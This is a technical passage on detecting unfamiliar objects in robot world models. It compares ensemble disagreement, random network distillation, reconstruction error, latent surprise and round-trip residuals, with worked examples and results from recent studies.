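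Many of these encoders also contain normalization layers that divide each image's features by their overall size. Features that differ only by a common factor, such as (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6), then become identical. The same layers can also stretch tiny differences. They enlarge the features (0.001, 0.002, 0.003) about a thousandfold, ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero. Batch normalization's scaling factors are fixed after training, so DUE's correction can limit them, but the correction does not work for a scaling factor that depends on the image.

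After the convolutions, another network combines the image features with the memory h and computes the probabilities of the categorical code. This step changes the number of dimensions, so it cannot have an identity skip connection. The network could learn to rely on the memory and respond weakly to the image, and an upper limit on its weights would not prevent this.

Finally, the model samples the code at random. Suppose the encoder preserves a trace of the glass that lowers the probability of the usual class in one of the 32 variables from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises the probability of another class by the same amount. The total variation distance between the distributions of sampled codes with and without this change is then 0.05. A detector that reads one sampled code with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 10% of such glasses, by the limit derived earlier. A detector that reads the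 probabilities themselves could catch all of them if ordinary blocks change that probability by less than 0.05.

A fair test in a world model would compare four encoders of similar size, covering each combination of with or without shortcuts and with or without spectral normalization. The builders would train the same dynamics model on each encoder and check how well it predicts familiar scenes, in case the constraint makes the robot worse at its task. They would then repeat the earlier photograph test, measuring distances between probabilities and adding ordinary blocks under a new lamp. A useful encoder would shift the latent state more for the glass and the greasy block than for ordinary blocks under the new lamp.

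## Ensembles in which each member has its own encoder

In an encoder ensemble, each member computes its own code from the image and predicts from that code. If one encoder gives a glass the code of a block and another gives it the code of an empty table, the members predict different results for the same action, and their disagreement is high. Members that share an encoder can't disagree in this way, because they all receive the same code.

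The limit on detectors that read a code still holds, but it now applies to the whole list of codes, E₁(o), E₂(o), …, E_K(o). Disagreement about the glass is guaranteed to equal disagreement about a familiar scene only if a single familiar image has the same code as the glass in every encoder. Even if each encoder merges the glass with something familiar, the two disagreements can still differ, as long as the encoders don't all merge it with the same image.

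### Three encoders with different leftover weights

In the two-number images from earlier, x₁ is the object's position and x₂ is its transparency, which is always 0 in the recordings. Suppose three encoders z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ all learn w₁ = 1 but keep different random starting values of w₂. The target is the position, so each code z is also a prediction of the position.

| Encoder | w₂ | Prediction for the familiar (1, 0) | Prediction for the new (1, 5) | The same, with w₂ a hundred times smaller |
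|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.985 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.005 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.020 |
| Standard deviation | | 0 | 1.76 | 0.018 |

Encoder A gives the transparent object the same code as a block at position −0.5, and encoder B gives it the same code as a block at 1.5. Both codes lie within the familiar range of −2 to 2, so neither encoder could detect on its own that the object is novel, but the two together can because no single block would get both codes.

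The last column shows the effect of weight decay. With the step size and penalty used earlier, w₂ shrinks a hundredfold in about 4,600 steps. The disagreement about the transparent object is then 0.018, slightly less than the 0.02 by which the three heads behind a shared encoder disagreed about an ordinary block at position 2. A threshold high enough to allow this much disagreement about ordinary blocks would miss the object.

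### Diversity that training removes

The disagreement in this example came entirely from the random starting weights, not from the recordings, and it lasted only as long as training left those weights unchanged. This affects how to build an encoder ensemble in several ways.

Training each member on a different sample of the recordings would not help here, because x₂ is 0 in every sample. Starting every member from the same pretrained encoder would be worse. If all three began with w₂ = 0.4, they would all predict 3.0 for the transparent object, so the ensemble would not flag it as unusual, though a density model might. One remedy is for weight decay to pull each weight towards its own starting value instead of towards zero, which leaves w₂ unchanged in this example.

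If a property varied in the recordings without affecting the target, such as the grain of the wood, the gradient removes it from every encoder, whatever the starting weights. If x₂ varies randomly with an average square of 1, a step size of 0.1 shrinks w₂ by 10% per step, or a hundredfold in 44 steps. An encoder ensemble could therefore fail to detect a hairline crack that looks like grain.

The number of members matters less than how often they make the same mistake. Suppose an ensemble has five encoders, and each merges 40% of new objects with blocks. If they make these mistakes independently, all five will miss the same object only about 1% of the time. But if the recordings and the loss lead every encoder to merge the same 30% of objects, adding encoders can't reduce the share that they all miss below 30%.

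Earlier experiments with image classifiers fit both possibilities. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that an ensemble of complete networks separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers better than one ordinary network, but Mukhoti and colleagues found that such ensembles did little better than guessing on ImageNet-O. Neither test included an ensemble with a shared encoder, so neither measures how much the separate encoders contributed.

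### Codes without common axes

Dynamics models that share an encoder can compare their predicted codes number by number, because each number has the same meaning for all of them. This isn't true of models with separately trained encoders. One model might store a block's position as x₁ and another as −x₁, with later layers in each that interpret the code correctly. For a block at position 1, their codes are 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1.41, although both models put the block in the same place. In a categorical code, class 7 of a variable can also mean different things in two models.

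The members therefore need a common quantity to compare. The next table shows three invented models' predictions for a firm grip on the glass.

| Model | What its code describes | Predicted next image | Predicted reward | Predicted failure margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A block | A block in the gripper | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | An empty table | A closed, empty gripper | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | A block further back | A gripper closed in front of a block | 0 | 0.8 |

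Comparing decoded images reveals all the differences, and Dreamer-type models already have a decoder. But running several decoders at every imagined step is slow, and comparing pixels gives too much weight to unimportant differences. Two models might draw the wood grain or the edge of a shadow differently, which would raise disagreement about familiar blocks too.

Rewards are single numbers on a common scale, so comparing them takes little compute. The comparison distinguishes the first model from the other two, but not the second from the third. If two encoders map the glass to the same latent states as different blocks that are equally easy to lift, the predicted rewards are the same.

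Failure margins are closest to what a safety filter needs, but here they are nearly the same across the models, even though the models' predictions differ about what is on the table. A lifted block, an empty table and a missed grip are all harmless, and the recordings contain no broken glass from which any model could learn to predict it. All the models therefore wrongly predict that gripping the object is safe.

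The builders could also train all the members to predict the same fixed target, such as a frozen pretrained network's features of the next image. These features give the members' predictions common axes, carry more detail than a reward and are less sensitive than pixels to small differences in how an image is drawn. If the frozen network merges the glass with a block, the members can still disagree, because each receives the image through its own encoder. But their predictions can't show disagreement about a property that the target features leave out, such as grease on a block.

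The latent safety filter of Seo and colleagues checks ensemble disagreement directly for the proposed action and also learns a value V to predict high disagreement several steps ahead. If V takes only the main encoder's code as input, it must be the same for the glass and the block whenever that encoder merges them, even if the other encoders keep them apart. The direct check would still work, but the filter could not use V to steer the arm away in advance. To do that, V would need the other members' codes as well, and training it would require every member to simulate the same rollout.

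### What existing world-model ensembles share

The lack of common axes is one reason earlier world-model ensembles kept a single encoder. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduced LOMPO, which learns a control policy entirely from recorded images. LOMPO has one encoder, one decoder and several transition models, which predict the next latent state. Each training step uses a randomly chosen transition model. Rafailov and colleagues wanted all the transition models to work in the same latent space, and they thought ensembles of full visual models would need too much memory and computation.

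LOMPO lowers the policy's reward where the transition models disagree, measured by the variance of the log-probabilities they assign to the predicted next state. When a real robot had to close a drawer, the resulting policy succeeded in 19 of 25 trials, while a similar latent method without the penalty never succeeded. The trials took place in the environment where the recordings were made, so they support penalizing unreliable dynamics but don't show that the method can detect new objects.

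Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, gave each ensemble member its own transition, reward and value models, but again a shared encoder and decoder. The members start from different weights and train on the data in different orders. The method measures how much their predictions of total reward differ, which could also be done with separate encoders. It adds a multiple of this disagreement to the average prediction, so that the agent explores where it might do much better than expected. Seyde and colleagues note that a negative multiple would make the agent cautious instead.

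Seo and colleagues explain in an appendix why they trained a separate ensemble of predictors instead of an ensemble of world models:

- A world model learns its codes and its dynamics together, so the next code that the members have to predict keeps changing, which can make training unstable.
- The dynamics learn by matching one distribution to another, so the standard way of training an ensemble, in which each member fits a fixed target, does not apply.
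- Training a randomly chosen transition model at each step, as LOMPO does, produced weaker representations and less reliable uncertainty in their experiments.
- World models are large and still growing. Their own method computes a code and its uncertainty in less than 0.1 seconds, and the ensemble takes up about 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

They tested a LOMPO-style ensemble on the simulated car that had to avoid two strips missing from its recordings.

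| Ensemble | Safe states classified as safe | Unsafe states classified as unsafe | Balanced accuracy | Test drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition models inside the world model | 0.846 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Separate predictors (UNISafe) | 0.931 | 0.951 | 0.941 | 0.967 |

The transition models had lower balanced accuracy than UNISafe because they classified more of the safe states as unsafe, about 15% compared with 7%. They also classified slightly more of the unsafe states correctly. Even so, fewer test drives stayed safe, so the fallback policy trained with them must have been worse at avoiding the strips.

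This comparison doesn't test separate encoders, because each ensemble uses a single encoder. The objections about moving targets and distribution matching are much weaker if the builders train several complete world models independently, because each model then learns from its own codes with its usual loss, as a single model does. The objection about size becomes stronger, since five complete models need about five times the training computation and memory of one.

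More recent designs also keep one world model and add small networks to it. *Simulus* (2025) uses four heads that predict the next observation, and blocks their gradients from reaching the shared model, so training them can't change the model's representation. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trains five heads on different random samples of the recordings and ends an imagined rollout when the heads' disagreement passes a threshold. *ELVIS* (2026), a method for controlling robots from images, uses an ensemble of value networks on one recurrent state-space model.

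A limited search for encoder ensembles in visual control from 2025 and 2026 found no latent world model in which every member had its own encoder, and no measurement of the resources needed to run one. Such systems may still exist.

### Ensembles of complete policies

The closest robotic work uses ensembles of policies, which map images directly to actions and so can each contain their own encoder. An action has the same meaning for every policy, so the policies' outputs can be compared even if their encoders' latent axes differ. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble of policies to insert a surgical needle in a simulator. When the policies disagree too much, the system returns control to the surgeon. The paper reports that the policies coped with a dropped needle, a moved camera and a moved tissue model in tests, and that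 the ensemble could detect unfamiliar situations.

An ensemble of policies reveals an unfamiliar object only if its members would act differently. If every policy would grip the glass like a block, they agree and the ensemble misses the glass. The ensemble also doesn't predict the result of an action that its members didn't propose, so it could serve as an extra alarm for a latent safety filter but couldn't replace the dynamics model.

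*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) compares disagreement within an ensemble of two policies with a score computed from one policy's internal features. The score is a Gaussian process variance that rises with distance from the training demonstrations. It was up to about 44 times faster than the ensemble to set up in each round of training and up to about 50 times faster to compute. In simulated household tasks, it ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as the ensemble did. It also detected most of the deliberate changes to camera images, instructions or robot state at least as well as the ensemble.

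This weakens the case for using a second policy, at least for the kinds of changes tested. It doesn't settle the question for merged objects, because the single-policy score depends on features that keep new inputs apart from familiar ones. Keller and colleagues state this separation as an assumption, and their training does not enforce it. Two policies are also the smallest possible ensemble, and comparing them can't reveal a mistake that both make.

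### Sharing part of the encoder

Members could share the early layers of an encoder and have separate later ones. If the shared layers take 80% of one encoder's computation, an ensemble of five needs 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as much computation as one encoder, compared with 5 times for fully separate encoders.

Every member loses whatever information the shared layers discard, so sharing layers is worthwhile only if collapse happens mostly in the later ones. Jimenez and Katzfuss's results with classifiers suggest that it does, but a world model may lose information at a different depth, for instance where it combines the image with its memory.

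### Random networks that read the image

Another way to protect diversity is to put it in weights that training can't change. With a random prior function, each member's prediction is the sum of a trained part gₖ and a fixed random part pₖ:

ŷₖ(o) = gₖ(o) + pₖ(o)

On familiar inputs, each member's trained part learns to make up the difference between its fixed random part and the correct answer, but it may not do so on new inputs. Suppose the fixed parts of three members respond to transparency with weights of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Since transparency never varies in the recordings, weight decay shrinks the trained weights for it to zero, but the fixed weights remain. The three predictions for (1, 5) are again about −0.5, 1.5 and 3.0, however long training lasts.

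Both the fixed part and the trained part of each member have to receive the image. If the fixed part receives only the shared code, it gives the same output for a glass and a block that the shared encoder maps to the same code. If only the fixed part receives the image, the trained part can't cancel the fixed part's response to details missing from the code, and the members may disagree more whenever the light changes.

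Random network distillation uses a fixed random network r and a second network s, which learns to reproduce r's output on familiar images. The novelty score for an image o is the squared error ‖s(o) − r(o)‖². Researchers developed this score to reward agents for exploring video games. As with Plan2Explore, an agent can do well in that setting even if the score misses many new scenes.

Weight decay harms this method less than it harms an ordinary encoder ensemble. Let r = 0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂, and let s start with a weight of 0.1 on transparency. Without decay, training on familiar inputs brings the position weight in s to 0.2 and leaves the transparency weight at 0.1. The error for (1, 5) is then 5 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 3.0, and it rises to 3.5 if decay shrinks the transparency weight in s to zero. But if r had a weight of only 0.01 on transparency, the error after the same decay would be just 0.05. Giving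 r many random outputs makes it less likely that all their transparency weights are this small.

A distillation score needs a real image, so it can check the start of a rollout but not the imagined codes that follow. It also doesn't measure consequences, so a new lamp may raise it as much as a glass does unless the builders collect images under different lamps. If a property varied in the recordings, s can learn r's response to it, even for values outside the recorded range. These examples are linear, and a deep network may generalize from familiar images to new ones better or worse than they suggest.

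### Disagreement in larger networks

Ensemble members with larger encoders may disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studied ensembles in which each member is itself the average of several networks. These averages become more alike as each one includes more networks. In the two-number example, if each member averaged 12 encoders with independent leftover weights of the same spread, the standard deviation for the transparent object would fall from 1.76 to 1.76/√12, or about 0.51, even though the object would be just as new.

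Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about pictures of house numbers, and novelty detection slowly got worse. Each classifier was a complete network with its own feature extractor, so this loss of disagreement doesn't require a shared encoder. Kirsch distinguishes it from feature collapse because it concerns the networks' predictions rather than the similarity of their features.

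A single wide network may average over many internal parts, much as an ensemble averages over its members. Kirsch proposes this as a hypothesis and supports it with experiments on ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits. Wider networks were about as accurate but disagreed less about both digits and unfamiliar pictures. They were still slightly better at ranking pictures of clothing as more unfamiliar than digits. Lower disagreement on unfamiliar images doesn't harm this ranking if disagreement on familiar images also falls enough, but a threshold calibrated for small encoders would be wrong for large ones.

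Kirsch also recovered some of the lost disagreement from one wide network. The method trains ten masks, each selecting different weights in every layer, while keeping the resulting smaller networks accurate. Their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. The same idea could turn one large image encoder into several with little extra training, since each mask would select different weights to process the image. However, the masks could not recover a property that training had removed from all the weights.

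## Detecting and repairing encoder errors with the image itself

When an encoder discards the difference between a glass and a block, the camera image still contains it. Three checks for such errors differ greatly in what they can detect. The first decodes the image's code back into a picture and compares that picture with the original. The second compares the code the model predicted with the code it computes from the new image. The third decodes a predicted code and encodes the result again, without using the new image.

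### Reconstruction error

The simplest check has three steps:

1. The encoder computes the code, z = E(o).
2. The decoder G draws a picture from it, G(z).
3. The score is the distance between that picture and the camera image, R(o) = ‖o − G(E(o))‖.

For the input (1, 5) in the two-number example, this score is 5, although the code looks normal. Like random network distillation, this check uses the image directly, so it avoids the limit on detectors that use only the code.

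Reconstruction error is especially suited to merged images. Suppose a new image o* has the same code as a familiar image o. The decoder then draws the same picture for both, and the triangle inequality gives

R(o*) ≥ ‖o* − o‖ − R(o)

If the two images differ a lot and the decoder reconstructs the familiar one well, it must reconstruct the new one badly. In the earlier calculation with 128 by 128 pixel images, replacing a block with a glass changed the image by about 10. If the decoder reconstructs the block to within 2, its error on a glass merged with the block is at least about 8.

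The same inequality implies that the check can miss small changes. A film of grease that changed the same 400 pixels by 0.05 would move the picture by 1.7, less than the ordinary error of 2. False alarms are also possible. The harmless shadow from the earlier calculation changed the picture by 22, so if the encoder ignores shadows, the rebuilt picture lacks the shadow and the error is at least 20.

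Reconstruction error also fails to flag unfamiliar images if the decoder rebuilds them well. An autoencoder that copied every picture perfectly would have zero error on both the glass and the block. But its encoder would have to give them different codes, so a detector that uses the code might still distinguish them. A filter could therefore use both checks, although both might miss a small difference such as grease.

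Mittag and colleagues warn that expressive autoencoders can rebuild unfamiliar inputs with low error. In their moon-lander experiment, reconstruction error had an average AUROC of 0.705, slightly below that of ensemble disagreement. At a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty readings, it also flagged about 67% of the normal ones. These figures don't carry over directly to camera images, because the detector received the lander's state.

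### Surprise

A Dreamer-type model also allows a comparison, without extra networks, between its posterior, which uses the new image, and its prior, which doesn't. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is called surprise. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) used it to detect changes in an agent's environment.

In the earlier example, where the memory made "block" 95% likely, surprise is about 3.0 if the encoder identifies the image as an empty table and 0.05 if it identifies the image as a block. Surprise can therefore detect a glass that the encoder merges with a familiar scene the model considered unlikely. If the encoder merges the glass with the predicted block, surprise stays at 0.05, because the image affects the score only through the encoder.

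Most detectors need a threshold that somebody has to choose. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead calculate one from the model at every step:

1. Compute the distribution over codes from the new image with an empty memory.
2. Compute the distribution with an empty memory and no image.
3. Measure how far each of these is from the full posterior, which uses both the memory and the image.
4. Subtract the first divergence from the second. This is the limit, and surprise above it counts as novelty.

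The limit measures how much the image helps by itself. Suppose the model gives "block" and "empty table" 50% each without memory or image, and an image alone makes the right answer 90% likely. If the full posterior gives the right answer a probability of 1, the limit is ln(1/0.5) − ln(1/0.9), or about 0.59. The surprise for the familiar block is 0.05, which is below the limit, while the surprise for the unexpected empty table is 3.0, which is above it.

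If the model gets no information from an image alone, the limit falls to zero and even slight surprise triggers the alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that this counteracts posterior collapse. It doesn't help, however, if the encoder interprets an image properly when the memory is empty but ignores it once the model can predict confidently from memory, because the posterior then equals the prior and surprise is zero whatever the camera records. Zollicoffer and colleagues also acknowledge that Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a true distance, so surprise could exceed the limit without any novelty.

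The experiments used agents trained with the second Dreamer in video games, simulated robot tasks and a grid world, then ran them in altered versions of each. In the unaltered versions, false alarms occurred in at most about 1% of cases. For selected results, the table gives the AUROC of surprise and the average number of steps between the change and the alarm. For comparison, it includes a score that measures the difference between a picture decoded from the prior and one decoded from the posterior.

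| Change | AUROC of surprise | AUROC of decoded pictures | Delay with surprise, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-crossing game, cars invisible | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 | At most 0.01 |
| Boxing game, one arm | 0.708 | 0.605 | 52.6 |
| Grid world, lava around the goal | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.11 |
| Walking robot, strong noise | 0.911 | 0.546 | 1.5 |
| Walking robot, light noise | 0.573 | 0.407 | 17.6 |
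| Four-legged robot, weaker damping | 0.512 | 0.448 | 89.8 |

Surprise worked best when a change contradicted a confident prediction, as when the cars vanished. It performed close to chance on the four-legged robot, where weaker damping changes how the body moves but not how it looks in a single picture. Comparing decoded pictures would also miss a glass merged with the predicted block, because both pictures would contain a block. In the lava test, Zollicoffer and colleagues found that no threshold on reconstruction error appeared to separate new frames from normal ones.

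Surprise can also flag scenes that are unfamiliar but harmless. In another grid-world test, the agent had always crossed from left to right and had rarely faced the back of a door. The intended novelty was a goal that no longer worked, but surprise flagged the door instead, and its accuracy was 0.49. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised the accuracy to 0.91.

If a glass is already on the table when the robot starts, an early alarm is weak evidence about the glass. Surprise tends to be high in the first steps of any episode because the memory is still empty and the predictions are poor. By the time the predictions improve, the memory already contains the encoder's code for the glass.

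### Rejecting corrupted sensors

In a follow-up study, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used surprise to decide which sensors an agent should ignore. They first trained DreamerV3 with randomly chosen sensors missing, so that a missing sensor would not itself cause surprise. If surprise is unusually high once the agent is running, their method looks for the subset of sensors that produces the least surprise and uses only those. Searching every subset would take too long with many sensors, so they use a faster selection method that performed about as well in their tests.

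The method was tested in a driving simulator with up to five inputs corrupted by noise, glare, jitter or delay, and at least one always left clean. As more sensors failed, its driving scores stayed higher than an ordinary agent's. It also did better overall than an agent that had trained with missing sensors but couldn't choose which sensors to use.

This rule suits a broken sensor better than a new object. Suppose the arm has two cameras, and the encoder maps the glass to the predicted block's code in one view but not in the other. The second view would then cause much more surprise than the first, so the method would discard it, even though it is the view that revealed the glass. None of the tests included this case.

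With only one sensor, the method switches to reconstruction error:

1. Encode the image with an empty memory, decode it and measure the average pixel error.
2. Accept the image if the error is less than five standard deviations above its normal average.
3. Otherwise, replace the image with a cleaned version and check again.
4. If the cleaned version also fails, ignore the image and continue from the model's own prediction.

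On a simulated four-lane road, this procedure gave the highest scores under every corruption tested. With 75% of the input frames corrupted, a similar procedure raised the average quality score of videos generated by Cosmos Predict 2.5, a large video model, from 0.755 to 0.810.

The cleaning step is risky when the image contains an unfamiliar object, because the Dreamer version cleans an image by redrawing it with the world model. If the model redraws the glass as a block, the new picture looks familiar and can pass the second check. Continuing from a prediction is also wrong if the prediction contains a block. When the first check fails, a safety filter should stop the arm or ask a person to look.

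### A world model that redraws unfamiliar scenes

In a much larger experiment, Hansen and Wang (2026) measured how well an encoder and decoder handle entirely new tasks. For *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, they assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

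Their model is based on Dreamer 4. The researchers first train an encoder and a decoder, each with 50 million parameters, to reconstruct images with up to 90% of their patches masked. The encoder turns each 224×224-pixel image into a code of 4,096 numbers. They then freeze both and train a dynamics model with 250 million parameters on the codes.

Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of error, which they call hallucinations. In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with the nearest familiar one, so the reconstructed image is wrong before the model predicts anything. In their example of an unfamiliar maze, the model might place the agent and goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data, and every later prediction would use those walls. The other two kinds arise in the dynamics model, which may ignore the action or predict physically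 implausible events.

To measure the quality of the rebuilt pictures, they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

The average was 38.3 dB on ten of the training tasks and 17.3 dB on the ten unseen tasks. These correspond to typical pixel errors of about 0.012 and 0.136, an elevenfold difference, so reconstruction error would distinguish the two groups well on average. But a whole new task usually changes far more of the picture than adding a glass to a familiar table does.

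A bad reconstruction doesn't prove that the encoder mapped a new maze to a familiar code, because the encoder might have given the maze its own code, which the decoder never learned to draw. One result suggests that the codes kept some information about the unseen tasks. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics model on random actions in these tasks, its predictions became more sensitive to the action. Giving it the wrong actions multiplied its error by 1.73, up from 1.29 before retraining. The codes must therefore have changed with the robot's actions in a way that the model could learn. A direct test would keep the encoder frozen and train a new decoder on pictures from the unseen tasks. If the new decoder could draw the correct walls, the codes must have contained that information.

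### The round-trip residual

Hansen and Wang also wanted a warning that works during imagined rollouts, when there is no camera image to compare. Their round-trip residual uses the predicted code ẑ:

1. Decode ẑ into a picture, G(ẑ).
2. Encode that picture again, E(G(ẑ)).
3. Measure the difference between the two codes, u = ‖ẑ − E(G(ẑ))‖.

If the dynamics model predicts a code unlike those the encoder produces from real images, the decoder may produce an odd image, and encoding that image is unlikely to return the same code. Residuals tend to be larger in scenes that change a lot, so Hansen and Wang divide u by m, the typical change in the code from one step to the next.

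A fully collapsed code passes this test. For example, the two-number encoder that keeps only the position, z = x₁, can be paired with a decoder that returns (z, 0). The new input (1, 5) has the code 1, which decodes to (1, 0). Encoding that gives 1 again, so the residual is zero. In general, u is computed from ẑ alone, without comparing it to the real input, so the total variation limit applies to u as it does to ensemble disagreement. If the glass has the same code as a block, the model makes the same predictions for both under the same action, so their residuals also match.

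Yet before finetuning, the normalized residual averaged 3.9 on the unseen tasks and 1.3 on ten familiar ones. After Hansen and Wang finetuned the whole model on recordings of people playing the unseen tasks, the average on those tasks fell to 1.0. If the new scenes and their predictions had all matched familiar ones exactly, including in how much the codes changed at each step, the two averages before finetuning should have been about the same. Complete collapse is therefore an unlikely explanation for these tasks as a whole.

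Dividing by m makes the size of the rise harder to interpret. Suppose an encoder maps all the pictures of a new task close together, so that the code changes by 0.025 per step instead of 0.1. If the residual stays at 0.1, the normalized value rises from 1 to 4. Partial collapse could therefore raise the score even if the round trip changed the predicted codes no more than before. The results for the unseen tasks include only the normalized value, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from u and how much from m.

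Hansen and Wang tested the residual as a detector only on new recordings of the 200 training tasks. They compared it with how much a prediction changes during its final calculation steps and how much it varies with the random starting noise. All three signals had a rank correlation of about 0.80, in absolute value, with the quality of the predicted video. In detecting tasks where the model did no better than repeating the last frame, the residual had an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.927 for the amount of motion alone.

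This comparison weakens the case for the residual. In a nearly still scene, repeating the last frame is hard to beat, and a small m also raises the normalized score. Some of the agreement among the three signals may come from dividing all of them by m. The residual did better than motion at identifying tasks where the model ignored the action (AUROC 0.887 versus 0.803). The tests did not include a detection score for perceptual hallucination, the error the residual was designed to detect.

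### Retraining on recordings of the new tasks

To repair the model, Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories for each unseen task and for ten familiar ones. They varied who or what chose the actions, and whether the encoder and decoder stayed frozen. The table gives results for the unseen tasks. The rollout gain compares the predicted video with repeating the last frame, so a negative value means the model did worse. The task score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

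| Source of new recordings | Parts retrained | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout gain (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | Dynamics only | 17.2 | −11.3 | Not given |
| Robot doing nothing | All | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | All | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Seeking high residuals | All | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | All | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
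| Human play | All | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | All | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Retraining only the dynamics barely improved the predicted videos, because with the old encoder and decoder, even a perfect prediction of the next code would have produced a picture with a reconstruction quality of only about 17 dB. Retraining the whole model removed this limit. Reconstruction quality on the ten familiar tasks stayed at about 39 dB, but the new training data included recordings of those tasks, so this result doesn't show what happens to tasks left out of the data.

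Retraining on recordings in which the robot did nothing raised reconstruction to 34.7 dB, but the task score was lower than with no retraining. Pictures of a new scene can teach the encoder and decoder to represent it without teaching the dynamics model how actions change it. Photographs of glasses on the table might likewise give the arm's encoder a separate code for them. The filter would still need recordings of what a firm grip does to them, and its classifier and value function would need retraining on the new codes.

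The task scores also give a reason not to judge a world model by its pictures. The model with 17.2 dB scored 0.276, but after retraining on random actions it scored 0.228, even though its pictures were far better. Each score averages only three episodes per task. The planner also started from actions suggested by a policy trained to imitate recorded actions, so some of the success may not depend on the model's predictions.

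Rebalancing the existing recordings did not remove the need for new ones. Hansen and Wang trained a version that drew equally on every task instead of favouring those with long recordings. This improved reconstruction by 0.44 dB across the 200 training tasks, but left it at about 17 dB on the unseen ones. They conclude that hallucination depends mainly on which data the model has trained on. The retraining results support this for perceptual hallucination, at least in simulation and at this model size.

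### Pretrained encoders

If narrow training data cause the problem, an encoder trained on a much wider range of images should handle new scenes better. Hansen and Wang compared their own encoder and decoder with ready-made ones on ten seen and ten unseen tasks.

| Encoder and decoder | Seen tasks (dB) | Unseen tasks (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 200 tasks | 38.3 | 17.3 |
| The same, after finetuning | 39.7 | 38.0 |
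| Wan 2.1 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| SD-VAE | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| Cosmos | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| DC-AE | 31.5 | 32.2 |

Wan 2.1, which comes from a video-generation model, rebuilt both groups equally well. Its code has 4,096 numbers per picture, as does Hansen and Wang's, so code length does not explain the difference.

Good reconstruction limits how much the encoder can have merged. At about 36.5 dB, the rebuilt picture typically differs from the original by about 5.8, measured over all the pixel values, so two pictures with the same code could differ by at most about 11.6. At this resolution, the glass from the earlier calculation would cover about 1,225 pixels and change the picture by about 18, so an encoder with these errors could not have merged it with the block. A film of grease that changed the same pixels by 0.05 would change the picture by only 3, and the encoder might still merge the pictures with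 and without it.

However, an encoder can reconstruct a novel image well without anything flagging the image as novel. Wan 2.1's reconstruction error was almost the same on seen and unseen tasks, so a threshold on that error could not separate them. The latent code contains the difference between a glass and a block, but the filter still needs a detector that responds to that difference.

The variational autoencoder that Jing and Boularias added to their world model is such a detector. They trained it to rebuild the DINOv2 features of the recordings, rather than the pictures. During planning, it also tries to rebuild the features that the world model predicts. The planner adds the error to the cost of each possible sequence of actions:

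cost = distance from the goal + w · (sum of the reconstruction errors)

The weight w determines how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar predictions. In three simulated tasks, a robot rearranged loose particles, a rope or a cloth. Averaged over five scenes per task, the final arrangement was 7% closer to the goal for the particles, 27% closer for the rope and 42% closer for the cloth. These figures use the best weight tried for each task. With the cloth, the distance to the goal rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased, so chance may account for some of the gain.

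The experiments show that avoiding unfamiliar predictions can help a planner that has little training data, but they don't test whether the detector can identify new objects. Its score depends only on the DINOv2 features, so it can't distinguish images that DINOv2 maps to the same features. If a greasy block has the same features as a dry one, the autoencoder reconstructs both equally well, however different the original images are.

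The arm's builders could test for this merger before relying on the features. They would photograph dry and greasy blocks under the same range of lighting, then train one classifier on the features and another on the pictures. If the feature classifier can distinguish new photographs of dry and greasy blocks, the features contain the difference, though a detector trained only on dry blocks might still miss it. If only the picture classifier can, the encoder has probably discarded the difference. If neither can, the camera may not record it, and the arm may need another sensor, such as one that measures slip in the gripper.
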